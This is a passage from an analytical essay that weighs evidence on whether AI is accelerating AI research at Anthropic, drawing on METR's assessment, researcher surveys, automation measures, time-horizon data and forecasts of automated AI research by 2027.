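Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Other developers may also have sped up less.

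People outside the company could easily have missed the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the released models fit a simpler pattern of steady progress with one jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and adding the latest of them raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic had nearly reached the same conclusion in the summer. In a public report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

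The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

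A ratio of 1.9 compares two average rates, so it could result from a single step up in late 2025 followed by a steady pace, or from a pace that is still climbing. Only the second would be the start of an intelligence explosion.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

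Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material covers estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to read it.

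Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposes more computing power for experiments as a rival cause. METR ruled out training compute but not experimental compute, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have been foolish not to give its researchers more of it as they became more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. Tadepalli expects experimental compute and help from AI to be about equally important.

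Google DeepMind's recovery also supports Tadepalli's view. If AI's help were now decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have moved further ahead. But in the six months to November, Google's released models went from far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic to competitive again. This argument is weaker than the one about compute, because Google's unreleased models may still be behind.

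Benchmark progress has also sped up before for reasons unrelated to automated research. The length of software tasks that models can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026. The post predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning, the stage after a model's training on text, used a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can raise spending on a new training stage very quickly while that stage is small, but can't keep doing so for long once it is large. METR's confidence about training compute makes this a poor explanation of Anthropic's recent pace, though it may help explain why progress first sped up.

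METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also redacted. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

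### How much faster the researchers would have to be

One way to test the 80% is to work out how much AI would have to help each researcher for the pace of progress to double, which Cotra does in three steps.

Progress in effective compute comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of it and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

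½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

If algorithms supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on trend, the speed-up in research labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times faster research labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the speed-up needed today is tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed.

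The second step assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly easily, setting *ρ* to 0 in the production function for research. If *ρ* is −0.4 instead, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about 22 times as much labour. If compute bottlenecks are that severe, AI's help to researchers is unlikely to explain a doubling of progress.

In October, staff at Anthropic reported a speed-up of about 12-fold, close to Cotra's figure. However, Anthropic's figure comes from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found a staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. People also find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

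Tadepalli shows that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. This assumes that having fifty times as many researchers speeds up the work only about sevenfold, because they duplicate effort and get in one another's way. Probably few people at the company would make that choice.

OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to keep using the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. Tadepalli converts both answers into a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

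That estimate is probably too low to compare with METR's, because GPT-5.2 was already helping researchers and the survey answers leave out whatever it contributed. The answers also come from a different company, and they can't fully explain what METR measured. If a 1.11-fold gain from AI's help multiplies with a 1.24-fold gain from extra experimental compute, progress is about 1.4 times as fast. This matches METR's figure for all developers but is well below its figure of 1.9 for Anthropic. However, Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be larger than the survey implies.

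### Code written and tasks automated

The companies' own indicators suggest a larger speed-up. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much this speeds up research. Kwa is a METR researcher but was giving a personal opinion, and some colleagues disagree with it. Kwa found that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output.

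A commenter on Kwa's note describes a case where coding once took half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace the other half. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could only do twice as much of the other work, so code output could at most double unless people wrote code they didn't need. An eightfold rise means that people have also changed how they work, perhaps by using code to test ideas they would once have thought through. Another commenter doubts that this helps much, because people can now test more product ideas but come across good ones about as often as before.

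By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its research that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is a very fast change, but a share of tasks is not a speed-up. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Cotra's tenfold speed-up would require the other 74% to go 7.4 times as fast, so most of the gain would have to come from tasks that people still lead. Supervising AI takes time too. AI's share of the work could also rise without benefiting research if AI did a lot of cheap extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

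Two measurements are also too few to predict reliably when the share will reach 100%. A straight line through them reaches 51% in January 2027 and 100% that November. An S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a new method replaces an old one, reaches about 92% in January 2027. Both projections assume that AI can eventually take over every task.

### METR's November capability update

On 20 November METR published tests of models that anyone can use, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

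METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes 50% of the time. It had been doubling about every four months. METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

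Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, so the first result is direct evidence of a gap in the feedback loop. It is also consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic, which concerned well-specified tasks. But the update covers only public models, so it can't show whether an unreleased model would do better.

The measurement problem had been growing all year. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks, it succeeds at nearly every task, so its score depends on the few long ones. METR had often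 guessed how long those would take a person.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. Plausible errors could make a time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length could change it, and could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

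The chart isn't a good way to detect recent acceleration, even if its average slope is reliable. Detecting it requires comparing the slope over the last few months with the earlier slope, and the latest models have the widest intervals.

### From METR's estimate to forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, drew the boldest conclusions from the METR assessment. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had barely changed the project's forecasts. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's best human researchers, would arrive before 2029. But on 10 November, all the project's forecasters said it would probably arrive in 2027.

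Lifland and colleagues start by isolating AI's contribution, which they put at a 1.7-fold speed-up. METR's figures lead there directly:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The weakest input here is the 80%, which is a guess whose basis is redacted. The choice of index matters almost as much, because the same calculation with METR's figure for all developers gives only 1.32.

They then predict the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

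| Method | Date | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Nobody knows how good AI's research taste is now |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may greatly overestimate them |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of task automation | Late 2027 | The last tasks may be much harder to automate |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 | The date depends on how much AI already helped a year ago |
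| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 | The model takes a software intelligence explosion as given |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | Very few simulations match |

The last method uses the project's main model, which simulates many possible paths of AI progress. With Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. When an observation is that surprising, the few simulations that match it may do so for the wrong reasons, and the model may need fixing. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

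The methods share much of their evidence, so their similar dates are weaker support than independent estimates would be. Several rely on data from a single company, and an error in METR's assessment would affect more than one of them. Most of the simple methods also ignore any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

The final step leads from automated AI research to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. The project gives this a 35–65% chance before 2028. Such a system would still fall short of superintelligence if large groups of experts could outdo it. Tadepalli considers this step the most disputed, because METR measured nothing that bears on it. Tom Reed argues that AI that can do all AI research may still lack data from other fields. Someone who thought last summer that this lack of data would hold AI back for years will find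 no reason in the METR assessment to change their mind.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The same project had earlier compared real progress with its own scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75%.

Results varied widely by measure. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Coding time horizons grew at the pace of one of the project's 2025 projections but at only 66% of the pace of another, which contained an error when it was published. AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule, mainly because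 Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much it helped in early 2025.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they put the takeoff somewhat later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

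Nine months after that grading, the project reported that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true because the grades average many measures up to July, while the later claim concerns one measure in the autumn. But the research speed-up was among the measures behind schedule in February, so either AI's contribution grew extremely fast during 2026 or one of the estimates is badly wrong. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

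### Naam's reading

In September Naam saw no sign of acceleration in the data and suggested that companies might need better AI just to keep progress from slowing.

METR's later data partly address this. If AI had only been making up for harder problems, Anthropic's pace would have stayed level, but on the central estimate it nearly doubled. Naam wrote before METR published its figures for unreleased models, and the figures for released models are compatible with his reading. His claim could still hold for the industry as a whole, since the figure for all developers is only 1.4 and one way of analysing Anthropic's own scores gives 1.1.

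The data do not settle Naam's larger claim that the loop is far too weak to cause runaway progress. Even a weak loop can speed up progress for a while if AI suddenly becomes useful to researchers, or if a company gives them more computing power. His claim would be refuted only if the pace kept rising after those inputs stopped growing faster than before.

### What another year of data could show

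Measuring the average pace for one more year might not show whether progress is still accelerating. If Anthropic holds its present rate until late 2027, it will make as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old pace. If the rate doubles again over that time, the figure will be about 2.7 years. Both figures lie within METR's present interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More frequent measurements would help, as would harder tests, because Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of the benchmarks in its index.

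If a software intelligence explosion is beginning, the pace of AI progress should rise from one quarter to the next, even after allowing for any growth in experimental compute. Anthropic and METR would have to publish that growth for outsiders to distinguish its effect from that of a software intelligence explosion. The share of research that needs people should also keep falling, and METR's staff should start to find AI-designed evaluations useful. The AI Futures Project forecasts that a company would be willing to do without its human researchers by the end of the year.

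Christiano's older view of a continuous takeoff also predicts that progress will speed up, but more evenly. Several developers should speed up, so the figure for all of them should rise well above 1.4. AI that is only fairly good at research should be bringing in large revenues and changing other industries before anything much stronger exists. If one company pulled far ahead while the economy hardly changed, that would count against his view. None of these measurements can test Byrnes's prediction, because he expects the decisive advance to come from an algorithm outside the present trend.

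If hard problems hold gains back, the pace should settle near its present level or fall towards its earlier one, even as companies add more AI labour each month. Automation would level off with people still doing some tasks, probably choosing problems and judging results. Scores on well-specified tasks might keep rising quickly. Narayanan and Erdil could accept all of that, but they would find it much harder to explain a year in which AI took over choosing research directions and progress sped up again.
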